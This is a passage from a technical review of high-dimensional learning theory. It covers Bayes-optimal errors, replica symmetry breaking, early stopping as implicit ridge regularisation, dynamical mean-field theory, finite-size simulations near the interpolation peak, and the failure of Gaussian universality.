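All these students minimise a training loss. The Bayes-optimal learner instead averages over all the teachers that could have produced the data. Its test error cannot rise with more data, because it does at least as well as a learner that ignores the extra samples, so its error curve has no interpolation peak. Optimally tuned ridge regression, which also has no peak, is the Bayes-optimal learner for a Gaussian teacher.

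In *Statistical physics of deep learning*, Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025) calculated the optimal error for networks with one or more hidden layers, broad classes of activation functions and widths proportional to d. The number of samples is of order d², comparable to the number of weights. The phrase "near interpolation" in the paper's subtitle refers to this scale, not to a peak in the error. With few samples, the optimal learner does about as well as a well-tuned kernel method, which, like random features, uses features fixed in advance. Beyond a critical number of samples, its hidden units begin to align with individual hidden units of the teacher, and the error drops below what any kernel method can achieve. In networks with several hidden layers, the layers make this transition one by one, starting with the one nearest the input.

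A quadratic network cannot undergo this transition. Its output depends only on WᵀW, so the data determine the directions the teacher uses but not the weights of its individual hidden units, as with the two pairs of units above. A quadratic network learns features in a weaker sense than a network with ReLU or tanh units.

Barbier and colleagues compared their theory with networks at d = 150 with 75 hidden units. They sampled weights from the Bayesian posterior, starting close to the teacher, and the error matched the prediction. A random-features model with about three times as many parameters as the network did worse, even with a tuned penalty. Starting close to the teacher matters because training from scratch can settle on a worse solution, which the theory also describes. Whether practical algorithms reach the optimum depends on the teacher, particularly on whether its output weights are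 discrete.

### What can fail without convexity

The leave-one-out argument assumes that adding one sample changes the rest of the fit only slightly. This can be tested with the equations themselves. Suppose message passing has reached its fixed point, and add a small random error to every weight. After one round, the mean squared error of the weights has changed by the factor

αV²E[(∂r/∂μ)²],

for isotropic data and a ridge penalty. If the factor is below one, the error dies out. Physicists call this the replicon condition.

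The factor is always below one for convex losses. The proximal operator gives V·∂r/∂μ = ∂z/∂μ − 1, so the factor equals αE[(1 − ∂z/∂μ)²]. For a convex loss, 1 − ∂z/∂μ lies between zero and one, so squaring it cannot increase it. The factor is therefore at most αE[1 − ∂z/∂μ] = 1 − λV, the number of degrees of freedom per weight, which is below one. For ridge regression the factor is αV²/(1 + V)². The denominator of the test error contains one minus this factor, so the error diverges at the interpolation threshold in the ridgeless limit, where the factor reaches one.

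With a non-convex loss, ℓ″ can be negative. Since ∂z/∂μ = 1/(1 + Vℓ″), a sample with negative curvature amplifies small changes, and 1 − ∂z/∂μ can become a large negative number whose square pushes the factor above one. Erba and colleagues and Boncoraglio and colleagues derived matrix versions of the test, and every solution they checked passed. Passing makes the equations self-consistent, but it does not rule out a better minimum elsewhere.

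If the proximal operator jumps, the curvature equation needs a correction. Consider the capped square loss ℓ = ½·min((y − z)², 1), which is constant for outliers more than a distance of one from the prediction. Let y = 0 and V = 3. If the left-out prediction μ satisfies |μ| < 2, the best choice is z = μ/4, but if |μ| > 2, the minimum is at z = μ. The fitted prediction therefore jumps from 0.5 to 2 at μ = 2, with a matching jump at μ = −2. If μ is a standard Gaussian, averaging ∂z/∂μ away from the jumps gives 0.28, and the jumps add another 0.16. Without the jump contribution, the formula V̂ = (α/V)(1 − E[∂z/∂μ]) overstates the effective curvature by about 30 per cent.

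In *Precise Asymptotics of Non-Convex M-Estimators*, Liu, Adhikari and Pandit (2026) derived the general form of this correction. The Onsager term in message passing contains the same average derivative, so the standard algorithm also goes wrong when the proximal operator jumps. They added the contribution of the jumps, estimated from the data, and proved state evolution for the corrected algorithm. They applied it to regression with the Cauchy loss, whose slope approaches zero for large residuals, and to a penalty that counts nonzero groups of weights. The inputs need not be Gaussian, as long as their distribution has no preferred direction.

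A fixed point of this algorithm is guaranteed to be a stationary point of the loss, but not necessarily the global minimum. Jumps also make the replicon test fail. A small error of size ε in the predictions pushes a fraction of about ε of the samples across a jump, and each of these moves by a fixed amount. The mean squared change is then of order ε, much larger than the original squared error of ε². The scalars m, q and V can therefore converge while individual weights keep changing.

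A failed replicon test usually means that the training loss has many well-separated minima of nearly the same depth. Two students trained on the same data could then end up far apart, so a single number q no longer describes the similarity between copies in the replica calculation. Physicists call this replica symmetry breaking. Parisi's theory of disordered magnets replaces q with a function describing the range of overlaps between copies. Catteau and colleagues assume replica symmetry and leave open whether it breaks for their attention layer when the penalty is weak.

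When there are many separated minima, efficient algorithms may also fail to find the global one. Montanari and Zhou (2026), in *Replica Symmetry Breaking and Algorithmic Thresholds in Empirical Risk Minimization*, asked which training and test errors an efficient algorithm can achieve in this regime. In their model, the labels depend on a few projections of the input, and the student learns a few projections of its own, as in a network with few hidden units. They describe a critical value of n/d. Above it, there is one best solution, which overlaps with the teacher, and efficient algorithms can find it. Below it, nearly optimal solutions may carry no information about the teacher, or efficient algorithms may be unable to find the best solution.

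Montanari and Zhou's algorithm runs ordinary message passing to an approximate fixed point, then takes many small steps that use the remaining freedom in the weights to reduce the training loss further. They proved which training and test errors the algorithm reaches. The small steps don't change the test error, because it depends only on the overlap with the teacher, which stays the same. Montanari and Zhou expect that no efficient algorithm can reach a lower training loss, but they have not proved a matching lower bound.

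Gradient descent came close to the theory's predicted training and test errors for a student with one hidden unit whose activation differed from the teacher's ReLU, so in this case the theory of the best efficient algorithm also describes ordinary training. The Bayes-optimal method, which knows the teacher's activation, had a much lower test error.

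## What happens when training stops early?

The six equations describe the weights at the minimum of the training loss, which gradient descent reaches only after unlimited training. Near the interpolation threshold, gradient descent converges so slowly that a real training run may end well before reaching the minimum. Stopping early is often an advantage when the labels are noisy.

### Stopping time as a ridge

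Gradient descent with small steps follows the negative gradient of the loss continuously in time, where the time t is the number of steps multiplied by the step size. Take the linear student with square loss, no penalty and starting weights of zero. The weights along the Hessian's eigenvectors then evolve independently. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue h,

dw/dt = h(w_∞ − w), so w(t) = (1 − e^(−ht))·w_∞,

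where w_∞ is the least-squares weight in that direction. By time t, the student has fitted the directions with h well above 1/t and has hardly started on those well below it.

Ridge regression keeps the fraction h/(h + λ) of the same least-squares weight. If λ = 1/t, this fraction is ht/(1 + ht), which is similar to gradient descent's 1 − e^(−ht). Both are close to ht when ht is small and close to one when it is large. In between, gradient descent keeps somewhat more of the weight (63 per cent against 50 per cent at ht = 1), but never more than 1.3 times as much. Stopping at time t therefore acts roughly like a ridge penalty of strength 1/t.

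With ρ = 1, the expected squared error along the eigenvector at time t is

e^(−2ht) + σ²(1 − e^(−ht))²/h.

The first term is the part of the teacher that the student has not yet learned, and the second is the label noise that it has already fitted. The second term never exceeds about 0.41σ²t, however small h is. The corresponding upper bound for a ridge penalty of strength 1/t is 0.25σ²t.

Early stopping can also correspond to other penalties. *Grokking through the Lens of Minimum-Norm Interpolation* (Kur, Rugina and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations of a small network in which each weight is a difference of products of trained parameters. When training stopped early, the network closely matched a penalised regression whose penalty depended on the size of the starting weights.

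### Training time near the threshold

The slowest time scale is the reciprocal of the smallest nonzero eigenvalue, which is (√α − 1)². Above the threshold, this time is 5.8 at α = 2 and 420 at α = 1.1. Below it, the time is 380 at α = 0.9. The step size must stay below two divided by the largest eigenvalue, or the weights diverge. At that limit, the slowest time corresponds to about 17 steps at α = 2 and almost 900 at α = 1.1.

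Averaging the error formula over the Marchenko–Pastur density gives the test error at any time. For σ² = 0.1:

| Training time t | α = 1 | α = 1.1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 6 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| 100 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.20 |
| 1,000 | 2.15 | 1.09 | 0.20 |
| 10,000 | 6.66 | 1.10 | 0.20 |
| Unlimited | infinite | 1.10 | 0.20 |

At t = 6 the error has no noticeable peak, and the errors at α = 1 and α = 1.1 are close to their lowest values over the whole of training. At α = 2, the lowest error is 0.187, near t = 4. The best ridge strength gives 0.370, 0.332 and 0.184 in the three columns, so stopping at a well-chosen time gives an error only about two per cent higher. Early stopping cannot do better than the best ridge here, because that ridge is Bayes-optimal for a Gaussian teacher. Early stopping works because the student first learns the large eigenvalues,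 through which it mostly fits the teacher, and last learns the small ones, through which the damaging noise enters.

At α = 1 the eigenvalues reach down to zero, so there is no longest time scale and the error never settles. Li and Goldenfeld showed that it grows as 0.66σ²√t. Ridge regression gives similar growth, since its error at the threshold is roughly σ²/(2√λ), or 0.5σ²√t with λ = 1/t. They also found that, close to the threshold on either side, the test error is σ²/|α − 1| times a single function of x = (α − 1)²t/4. Near α = 1, x is the smallest nonzero eigenvalue times t. The function rises like √x at first, reaches 0.90 at x = 1 and levels off at one. Simulations with 10,000 samples at various α collapsed onto it. At α = 1.1 and t = 420, where x = 1.05, the eigenvalue density gives 89 per cent of the final noise error, close to the 0.90 at x = 1.

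With a ridge penalty λ, x becomes ((α − 1)²/4 + λ)t, so the penalty also shortens training. At α = 1 with λ = 0.01, the error settles after a time of order 100.

Li and Goldenfeld also let each step use only a random fraction γ of the samples. When the steps are small and there is no ridge penalty, this slows training by the factor γ and does not change the final error. With a penalty λ, it does change the final error, which they attribute to sampling noise moving the weights towards flatter minima that generalise better. Their formula allows a simpler explanation, because the final error depends on λ and γ only through λ/γ. Training on half the samples at each step therefore has the same effect on the final error as doubling the ridge, which helps if the ridge is too weak and hurts if it is too strong.

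### A peak that takes time to form

Bodin and Macris (2021), in *Model, sample, and epoch-wise descents*, solved the whole course of training for random features with a ridge penalty and random starting weights. Training again multiplies the contribution of each eigenvalue h by factors of e^(−t(h + δ)), where δ is a rescaled ridge strength. The rest of the calculation uses a few densities over the eigenvalues, which depend on the feature matrix and do not change with time. Random matrix theory gives these densities through a system of 169 equations, which reduces to 39 because many of the unknowns are zero, and then to ten with computer algebra. Once those ten are solved, the training and test errors at any time t can be calculated by integration, without simulating the earlier steps.

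In their derivation, Bodin and Macris assumed that the random matrices concentrate around their averages and that Gaussian features can replace the real ones. They did not prove this for their setting, but simulations agreed with the formulas.

In an example with a ReLU-like activation and three samples per input coordinate, the fully trained student's test error peaks where the number of features p equals the number of samples n. This peak appears only after a definite training time. Between t = 1 and t = 10, the test error at n = p reaches a minimum below its final value. When the activation is nearly linear and the noise is strong, there are two peaks, and the one at n = d appears to form before the one at n = p. The spectra suggest that this happens because the smallest eigenvalues take longest to fit and reach zero only at n = p.

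In models with many more features than samples, the training error settles early, but the test error stays on a plateau and drops to a second, lower one much later. With twice as many features as samples, a weak ridge and large starting weights, the test error can fall, rise in a long bump and fall again. Nakkiran and colleagues had seen similar bumps during training in deep networks. Bodin and Macris do not explain the late drop, but the factor e^(−t(h + δ)) suggests a cause. Along the directions with h = 0, the data do not affect the weights, so only the penalty removes the random starting weights, which takes a time of about 1/δ. For λ = 0.001 and ten times as many features as samples, 1/δ is 10,000.

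### From numbers to functions of time

The explicit solutions above require a square loss and fixed features. Dynamical mean-field theory, which physicists developed for disordered magnets, describes training more generally. It replaces the numbers V, m and q of the static theory with functions of two times. The response function R(t, s) is the change in a typical weight at time t per unit of a brief push at time s. The correlation function C(t, s) is the average product of the weight errors w − w* at times t and s, so the test error at time t is C(t, t) + σ².

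In the proportional limit, every weight follows the same random equation. For the linear student trained on all samples at once, it is

dw/dt = −∫ K(t, s)(w(s) − w*) ds − λw + noise.

The integral runs over all earlier times because moving one weight changes the samples' residuals, the other weights adjust to the new residuals, and their adjustment later affects the first weight. The kernel K, which is α times the inverse of the operation "identity plus R", accounts for this delayed reaction. Both K and the noise variance follow from R and C, which are averages over the solutions of the equation. The theory must therefore be solved self-consistently, like the six equations, except that the unknowns are functions rather than numbers.

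If training settles, R depends only on the elapsed time τ = t − s. A constant push that began long ago then moves the weight by the push times the integral of R, which is V by definition. The integral of the kernel becomes α/(1 + V), which is the effective curvature V̂, and the noise settles to a constant random value with variance q̂. Setting dw/dt to zero gives back the leave-one-out formula for a trained weight.

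Linear regression allows a direct check because R(τ) is the average of e^(−(h + λ)τ) over the eigenvalues h, and its integral is the average of 1/(h + λ). Without a penalty (λ = 0), R falls to 0.02 within 6 time units at α = 2 but takes about 100 at α = 1.1. The integrals are 1 and 10, which match the static formula 1/(α − 1).

For most models the equations have no closed-form solution and must be integrated numerically on a grid of times. Bodin and Macris left open how their formulas relate to this theory. Li and Goldenfeld have since solved the mean-field equations analytically near the threshold for plain linear regression. Their value for the integral of R satisfies the static quadratic for V.

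### Below the threshold, training keeps a trace of its start

Below the threshold, a fraction 1 − α of the eigenvalues is zero. Without a penalty, a push along the corresponding directions meets no resistance, so R levels off at 1 − α. Its integral therefore diverges, and Li and Goldenfeld call the susceptibility undefined in this phase. Under a constant push F, a typical weight eventually moves at the constant speed (1 − α)F instead of settling at a new value. Li and Goldenfeld compare this with a superconductor, in which a current persists without a driving field.

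The change at α = 1 can be described as a transition from equilibrium to non-equilibrium dynamics. Above the threshold, the dynamics obey the fluctuation–dissipation theorem, which links a system's spontaneous fluctuations with its response to a perturbation. Below the threshold, the theorem fails, and training is confined to the part of weight space reachable from its starting point. Physicists call this broken ergodicity.

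The static theory gives V = (1 − α)/λ + α/(1 − α) for small λ, which is finite for every positive penalty and infinite in the ridgeless limit. The two results don't conflict. With a penalty, the persistent part of R decays as (1 − α)e^(−λτ), and its integral is the term (1 − α)/λ. Without one, the integral of R up to a long time t is about

(1 − α)t + α/(1 − α),

which is the static formula with 1/t in place of λ. An "undefined" susceptibility and an infinite V are the same fact.

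The order of the two limits does matter for the test error. In the static theory, training runs to the end at fixed λ and then λ goes to zero, which removes every trace of the starting weights. Li and Goldenfeld set λ to zero first, so random starting weights add to their final error. If the weights start at zero, the two errors agree. With λ = 0.0001 the extra error would eventually vanish, but it takes about 3,500 time units to halve.

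The paper's title attributes generalization beyond overfitting to broken ergodicity, and the equations support only part of that claim. The data cannot push noise into the zero-eigenvalue directions, but the preserved starting weights only add to the error. Just below the threshold, the error falls as α decreases because the smallest nonzero eigenvalues move away from zero, so the noise that the student fits along the corresponding directions adds less error.

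### Gradient flow in quadratic networks

In a network with trained hidden units, the loss is non-convex and it is not obvious that gradient descent reaches the solution that the static equations describe. Martin, Biroli and Bach (2026), in *High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks*, studied this for networks that square their inputs, where α = n/d². They derived mean-field equations for the whole of training, in which the student's weight matrix W remains a full matrix and does not reduce to a few scalars. To find where training ends, they assumed that at late times the response decays quickly and the noise becomes constant. The dynamics then simplifies to

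dW/dt = 2r(Z* + noise − WWᵀ)W − 2λW,

where Z* is the teacher's matrix and the noise is a symmetric Gaussian matrix. The student is pulled towards a noisy copy of the teacher, and the single number r, the integral of a response function, sets the strength of the pull.

Martin and colleagues interpret r as the curvature of the loss near the end point. In their formulas, the training loss is r² times the test loss. For the square loss, the leave-one-out argument gives the same relation with 1/(1 + V) in place of r. So r = 1/(1 + V), which is the fraction of samples left over after the fit.

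As in ridge regression, when λ goes to zero, r also goes to zero below the interpolation threshold but stays positive above it. When r is zero, the loss is flat around the end point, which suggests that the minimisers form a continuous set. When r is positive, the minimiser should be isolated, apart from rotations of the hidden units that leave the network's output unchanged. For students with fewer hidden units than input dimensions, r describes only the neighbourhood of the end point, and there may be separate minima elsewhere.

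If the student has at least d hidden units, the end point agrees with the static solution of Erba and colleagues. The new equations also cover narrower students. With noiseless labels and a teacher with 0.3d hidden units, the threshold is α ≈ 0.378 for students with at least 0.65d hidden units, as in the static theory, but 0.255 for a student with 0.3d, because it has fewer free parameters. The simplification at late times is an assumption, but gradient descent at d = 100 closely matched the predicted errors over a wide range of settings. These included narrow students, for which a stability analysis had raised doubts.

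In the same simulations, with noisy labels and a weak penalty, the test error first falls during training and then rises, so stopping early would give a lower error. The rise is small when data are scarce and grows with α. With enough noise, it grows so much that more data makes the final error worse, as in double descent. A stronger penalty reduces the rise. Learning and overfitting happen on the same time scale in this network. Martin and colleagues contrast this with a 2025 result by Montanari and Urbani, who found separate time scales for a different class of activations, which leaves more time to stop before overfitting begins.

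Without any penalty, the result of training again depends on the starting weights below the interpolation threshold, but in simulations this dependence disappears above it. This affects how much data the network needs. In the earlier noiseless example, where the teacher has 0.2d hidden units and the student has d, training with a vanishing penalty recovers the teacher once α reaches about 0.256. Based on their simulations, Martin and colleagues conjecture that training with no penalty recovers it only once α reaches the interpolation threshold of 0.34, which requires about a third more data.

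## How well do simulations and real data match?

The equations hold exactly only for infinitely large problems with Gaussian inputs. Simulations on Gaussian data show how large a problem has to be for the equations to be accurate, and comparisons with real data also test the Gaussian assumption.

### Gaussian data at finite size

For a fair comparison, the simulation and the formula must use the same α, λ, ρ and σ², with nothing adjusted to improve the fit, and the test error must be measured on samples not used in training. They must also follow the same conventions. Some papers divide the training loss by n, which changes the meaning of λ, and some leave the label noise out of the test error. A mismatch in either convention can look like a failure of the theory.

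Rocks and Mehta ran simulations with 512 samples and at least 1,000 runs per point, using a ridge of λ = 10⁻⁶ in place of the ridgeless limit. To separate bias from variance, they trained two students on different training sets in each run and multiplied their errors on the same test inputs. The students' chance errors are independent and cancel on average, which leaves the squared bias. The results agreed closely with the theory, but at points exactly on a phase transition they averaged 150,000 runs.

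Least squares shows why the threshold needs so many. For isotropic Gaussian inputs and n ≥ d, the test error at any finite size has exactly the same distribution as

σ²(1 + A/B),

where A is a sum of d squared standard Gaussians and B is an independent sum of n − d + 1 of them. A comes from the label noise. B is the squared length of one column of the input matrix outside the span of the other d − 1 columns, the same quantity that gave the curvature left to one weight. The average of 1/B is 1/(n − d − 1), so the mean test error is

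σ²(1 + d/(n − d − 1)),

which tends to the ridgeless formula σ²α/(α − 1) as the problem grows. With σ² = 0.1:

| d | n | Predicted limit | Exact mean | Median | Standard deviation of one run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 0.200 | 0.201 | 0.199 | 0.020 |
| 100 | 110 | 1.10 | 1.21 | 1.06 | 0.62 |
| 1,000 | 1,100 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.10 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 100 | infinite | infinite | 22 | infinite |
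| 1,000 | 1,000 | infinite | infinite | 220 | infinite |

The accuracy of the limit depends mainly on n − d, the number of samples minus the number of weights. The error caused by noise in the weights is (n − d)/(n − d − 1) times its limit, and its relative spread between runs is roughly √(2/(n − d)). With 1,000 weights and 1,100 samples, one run typically misses the prediction by 0.15, fifteen times the finite-size shift of 0.01. A plot with one run per point will therefore look ragged near the threshold even where the theory is right. With 512 samples and α near 1.1, the finite-size shift is about 2 per cent, and 1,000 runs determine the mean to about 0.7 per cent.

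Below the threshold, the exact mean test error for a teacher of length ρ = 1 is (1 − n/d) + σ²(1 + n/(d − n − 1)). With d = 100, n = 90 and σ² = 0.1, it is 1.20, compared with 1.10 in the limit where n and d grow with n/d fixed at 0.9.

At n = d, B is the square of a single Gaussian number, which can be arbitrarily close to zero, and the mean of 1/B is infinite. The mean is also infinite at n = d − 1 and n = d + 1. At n = d + 2 and n = d + 3 the mean is finite but the variance is infinite, so the usual error bars are meaningless. Averaging more runs does not help at n = d, because the chance of a test error above T falls only like 1/√T, so the average over N runs tends to grow in proportion to N. At n = d = 100, half of all runs give errors between about 8 and 99, but one run in a hundred exceeds 60,000.

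Simulations at the threshold should therefore report the median and the quartiles. The median at n = d is about 0.22d for σ² = 0.1, so it grows with the problem size, as an infinite limit requires. Alternatively, simulations can add a ridge and be compared with the prediction for that ridge. The mean is then finite, because the ridge limits the noise error in each direction to σ²/(4λ). The ridge must be strong enough that several eigenvalues of the Hessian lie below it, or the smallest eigenvalue still determines the outcome of each run. At λ = 10⁻⁴ and d = 1,000, about six eigenvalues do. In Rocks and Mehta's simulations, fewer than one did on average, which helps explain why they used 150,000 runs.

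### Bounds for finite problems

Most losses have no exact formula like this one, and theorems give bounds instead. Loureiro and colleagues proved a probability bound for fully trained students, but it rules out only deviations well above n^(−1/4). In least squares, the deviations shrink like n^(−1/2) at a fixed α above the threshold.

Celentano, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *State evolution beyond first-order methods I*, proved the faster rate for a large class of algorithms on Gaussian data. Some updates in this class multiply the data matrix by the current vectors and apply a smooth function to the result, as gradient descent and message passing do. Others solve a whole regularised fitting problem at once, and the paper calls these saddle updates. Training a ridge student to the end is a single saddle update. Take an algorithm that makes T updates, at most one of them a saddle update.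 With probability at least 1 − δ, smooth averages over its weights and residuals differ from the state evolution prediction by at most

C(T!)²√(log(10T²/δ)/n).

Each saddle update after the first halves the exponent of 1/n. With three saddle updates, the bound shrinks like n^(−1/8), so halving the bound takes 256 times as many samples.

The rate is useful, but the bound can't serve as an error bar. With C = 1, n = 1,000,000 and δ = 0.01, the bound is 0.11 for three updates and 46 for five, and a single round of approximate message passing takes four. The paper gives no value for C, which may grow with T. If C stays constant, the theorem covers a number of updates that grows slightly more slowly than log n. For saddle updates, the proof also requires a loss and a penalty whose curvature stays above a fixed positive value. This excludes the logistic and hinge losses and the ridgeless limit,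 so the theorem does not cover the infinite peak.

### Real images

Independent Gaussian inputs are a convenient assumption. *Shaping double descent in quantum extreme learning through model design* (2026) proves double descent for least squares on such inputs but acknowledges that they often have little practical use.

Loureiro and colleagues applied the equations to photographs and handwritten digits. In their model, the teacher and the student may use different features of the same sample, as long as all the features are jointly Gaussian. The equations then need the covariance matrix of the student's features, the covariance between these features and the labels, and the mean squared label. For a dataset of 70,000 images, they treated the whole dataset as the population and computed these quantities as averages over it. They then trained students on small random subsets.

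Nobody knows the true rule behind the labels of real images, but Loureiro and colleagues proved that every linear teacher that reproduces all the labels leads to the same prediction, because the teacher enters the equations only through the averages above. The procedure has no free parameters. However, it uses the labels of all 70,000 images, so it can test the theory but cannot forecast results from the training set alone.

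The first task was to classify MNIST digits as odd or even using ridge regression with λ = 0.01. The student's inputs were raw pixels, random features, the features of a scattering transform (a fixed set of image filters), or the infinitely wide limit of the random features. The predicted test errors, including the position of the peak, agreed with averages over ten runs in all four cases.

The second task used Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing images, with λ = 10⁻⁵. Loureiro and colleagues trained a three-layer network on the full dataset to separate clothes worn above the waist from those worn below. They then kept its 2,352 hidden units as features and retrained only the last layer on subsets of the data. Theory and experiment agreed closely for features taken at several stages of the network's training. Over 200 passes through the data, the rank of the feature covariance fell from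 2,352 to 380. The peak moves with the rank, so it occurs at a much smaller sample size for the trained features.

The predicted test error no longer matches the measured error once n approaches the full 70,000 samples. In the model, a student that can express the teacher recovers it given enough data, so its predicted test error goes to zero. The error on real images stays positive however many samples the student is trained on.

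The theory also stops matching real data when the squared error is replaced by another measure. In the same Fashion-MNIST experiment, it clearly mispredicted the share of misclassified images. It also failed for logistic regression trained to separate animals from other objects in greyscale CIFAR10 photographs. With 2,048 samples and 1,024 features, the distribution of the student's outputs on real photographs differed visibly from the predicted Gaussian, especially in the tails.

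Logistic regression did match the theory on artificial photographs. A generative network turned 100 Gaussian numbers into a CIFAR10-like image, and a second network, the teacher, which was trained on real photographs, supplied the label. Logistic regression used features from a third network. The theory reproduced the test error and the number of samples at which the training loss first rises above zero. These images look realistic, so realistic appearance does not determine whether the theory works. Both the inputs and the labeling rule differ from the real case. Loureiro and colleagues leave open whether another teacher would reproduce the curves for the real photographs.

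### Why Gaussian formulas can work on other data

Gaussian universality is the claim that errors on non-Gaussian features equal those on Gaussian features with the same mean and covariance. For this to hold, the leave-one-out argument needs the teacher's output and the left-out prediction to be jointly Gaussian, and the response xᵢᵀH⁻¹xᵢ/d to be the same for every sample. The individual features need not be Gaussian. A prediction is a sum of many terms, each a weight times a feature, and by the central limit theorem such a sum is close to Gaussian if the features are not too strongly dependent and no small group of terms dominates.

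For the square loss, the equations contain only the mean square of the residual (y − μ)/(1 + V), so they need only the variances and covariance of the outputs, whatever the shape of their distribution. This is why ridge regression on images can follow the Gaussian theory while the classification error of the same student does not.

Equal responses remain necessary even for the square loss. Suppose half of the inputs are Gaussian vectors with variance 0.2 per coordinate and the other half have variance 1.8, so that the overall covariance is still the identity. A sample with variance s² then has response s²V, and counting degrees of freedom for a ridgeless student gives

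α·E[s²V/(1 + s²V)] = 1.

At α = 2 the solution is V = 1.67 instead of the Gaussian value of 1, so with σ² = 0.1 the test error is 0.27 instead of 0.20. As α approaches 1, V grows as 2.8/(α − 1). The peak stays at α = 1, but near it the error is 2.8 times the Gaussian prediction. The good match on MNIST suggests that differences in length between images matter little for those features.

The first universality proofs covered inputs with independent coordinates. In 2022 Hu and Lu, and separately Montanari and Saeed, extended them to dependent features. Their results include random features in the proportional limit, for a broad class of losses. Wen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it*, describe the common strategy, which has three steps:

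1. Find a set of weight vectors for which the teacher's output and the student's prediction have nearly the same joint distribution under the true features as under Gaussian ones.
2. Show that the trained weights almost always belong to this set.
3. Replace the training samples with Gaussian samples, one at a time or along a continuous path, and show that the smallest training loss hardly changes.

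The last step works because adding a sample raises the smallest loss by min_z [ℓ(y, z) + (z − μ)²/(2V)]. The average increase depends on the features only through the joint distribution of y and μ, which the first step controls.

This proves that the training loss is universal. To extend the result to the test error, the proof adds a small multiple τ of the test error to the training objective. The derivative of the minimum with respect to τ, at τ = 0, is the test error of the trained student, so if the minimum is universal for every small τ, the test error is too. This argument needs a loss with enough curvature. Without that curvature, a slight change in the data could move the weights a long way while barely changing the minimum loss.

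### Failure when n is of order d²

Gaussian universality can fail even when the inputs are Gaussian. Wen and colleagues studied random features where the number of samples n and the number of features p are both of order d². With this much data, the student learns the quadratic part of the teacher as well as the linear part.

If the teacher depends on the input only through its projection g onto one fixed direction, the student's prediction on a new input contains a multiple of (g² − 1)/√2 plus approximately Gaussian noise. The quadratic term (g² − 1)/√2 has mean zero and variance one, like a standard Gaussian, but it is positive for only 32 per cent of inputs instead of half. In general, the quadratic part of a prediction is a sum over eigenvectors of a matrix, and each eigenvalue multiplies a term of this kind. The sum is close to Gaussian if all the eigenvalues are small, but not if one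 dominates.

Wen and colleagues compared two teachers with d = 50, n = 1,250, ReLU features and λ = 0.001. Both had quadratic and cubic parts of the same total strength. One teacher depended on a single direction, and the other had its coefficients spread at random over all products of coordinates. The Gaussian model gives the same prediction for both. They trained students with either the square or the hinge loss and measured either the squared error or the share of misclassified inputs. The spread-out teacher matched the Gaussian prediction in all four combinations of loss and test measure. The single-direction teacher matched it only for the square loss with squared error.

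For classification, the Gaussian model also misplaces the interpolation threshold when the labels carry information. This was tested with d = 50 and n = 1,125 by recording how often, over 60 trials per setting, some weight vector classified every training sample correctly. When the labels are coin flips, Cover's threshold of p = n/2 holds for any features in general position. With informative labels and the logistic loss, the Gaussian model also gets the curve around the threshold wrong. It still predicts the whole curve correctly for the square loss and squared error.

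The repair keeps the few informative directions exact and treats only the rest as Gaussian. For a teacher with one direction, the repaired model keeps g and g² − 1 as they are and replaces everything else with Gaussian noise of the same covariance. Gordon's comparison theorem still applies to the Gaussian part, and a few scalars again determine the error. The repaired model reproduced the measured threshold. It also reproduced the double descent of logistic regression with d = 40, n = 1,200 and λ = 10⁻⁴, where the test loss peaked as p grew.

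The proof covers smooth convex losses, polynomial activations and a ridge that shrinks slowly as d grows. It does not cover the exact ridgeless limit, so the evidence at the threshold comes from simulations. The test-error theorem also requires the loss to have some curvature at every prediction of ordinary size. Wen and colleagues expect problems with n of order d³ or larger to need more exact terms.

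The theories of quadratic networks and attention layers use the same Gaussian replacement and still match simulations. The teacher models in these theories typically have a number of hidden units proportional to d, so no single direction dominates.

### Failure in the proportional limit

*Characterization of Gaussian Universality Breakdown in High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Minimization* examines the same question when n is proportional to d and the inputs are not Gaussian. It distinguishes three properties that earlier work often conflated: whether errors equal those on matched Gaussian data, whether predictions on new inputs are Gaussian, and whether the trained weights are Gaussian. The errors can match even when the predictions are not Gaussian.

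In an experiment with 30 weights and 50 samples, the input coordinates were independent and bimodal, and the labels came from a linear teacher with noise. The training loss was a weighted mixture of the squared error and the absolute error. With the squared error alone, matched Gaussian data gave the right test error even though the model's predictions were clearly not Gaussian. When the loss included any absolute error, the test error from the Gaussian data was wrong. The ratio of samples to weights stayed at 5/3, so the experiment shows an error in the level of the curve but does not test the peak.

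The explanation starts from the trained weights. Write them as their average over many training sets, w̄, plus a fluctuation that changes from one training set to the next. Many samples contribute to the fluctuation, so its effect on a prediction is Gaussian for almost any data. The average w̄ is the same every time, and the term w̄·x/√d keeps the shape of the data. A prediction on a new input is therefore approximately

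w̄·x/√d + Gaussian noise,

and it is Gaussian only if the first term is. For isotropic Gaussian inputs and a teacher with ρ = 1, w̄ is simply m·w*, which returns the theory used so far.

The proposed fix keeps the fixed-point equations but replaces the Gaussian prediction with this sum. Because w̄ is a vector with d entries, a few scalars are no longer enough in general. They are enough when the inputs consist of a few structured directions plus Gaussian noise. For two classes centred at c and −c, with noise of covariance K and a ridge penalty, w̄ is proportional to (λI + V̂K)⁻¹c, so only its length remains to be found.

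The paper also tests the corrected theory on MNIST, with the digits 3 and 6 in one class and 4 and 7 in the other. The student's outputs were not Gaussian, and Gaussian data with the same mean and covariance gave substantially different performance. The corrected theory followed both the distribution of the outputs and the measured performance. These results are compatible with the success of Loureiro and colleagues on MNIST, because their work there concerned ridge regression and the squared error.

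The correction has weaker foundations than the Gaussian theory. It relies on a conjectured extension of Gordon's comparison theorem to non-Gaussian data, and the formula for the predictions assumes that the trained weights are approximately Gaussian. According to the paper, no counterexample to this assumption is known in the proportional limit. The paper's conditions on the data exclude inputs whose lengths vary strongly, like the mixture of variances above.

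Under the general threshold condition, α(1 − E[∂z/∂μ]) = 1, the loss determines whether non-Gaussian predictions can move the threshold. For the square loss, ∂z/∂μ is the same for every sample, so the threshold stays where n equals the rank of the features. For the logistic and hinge losses, ∂z/∂μ varies between samples, and non-Gaussian predictions can shift the threshold as well as the error on either side of it.
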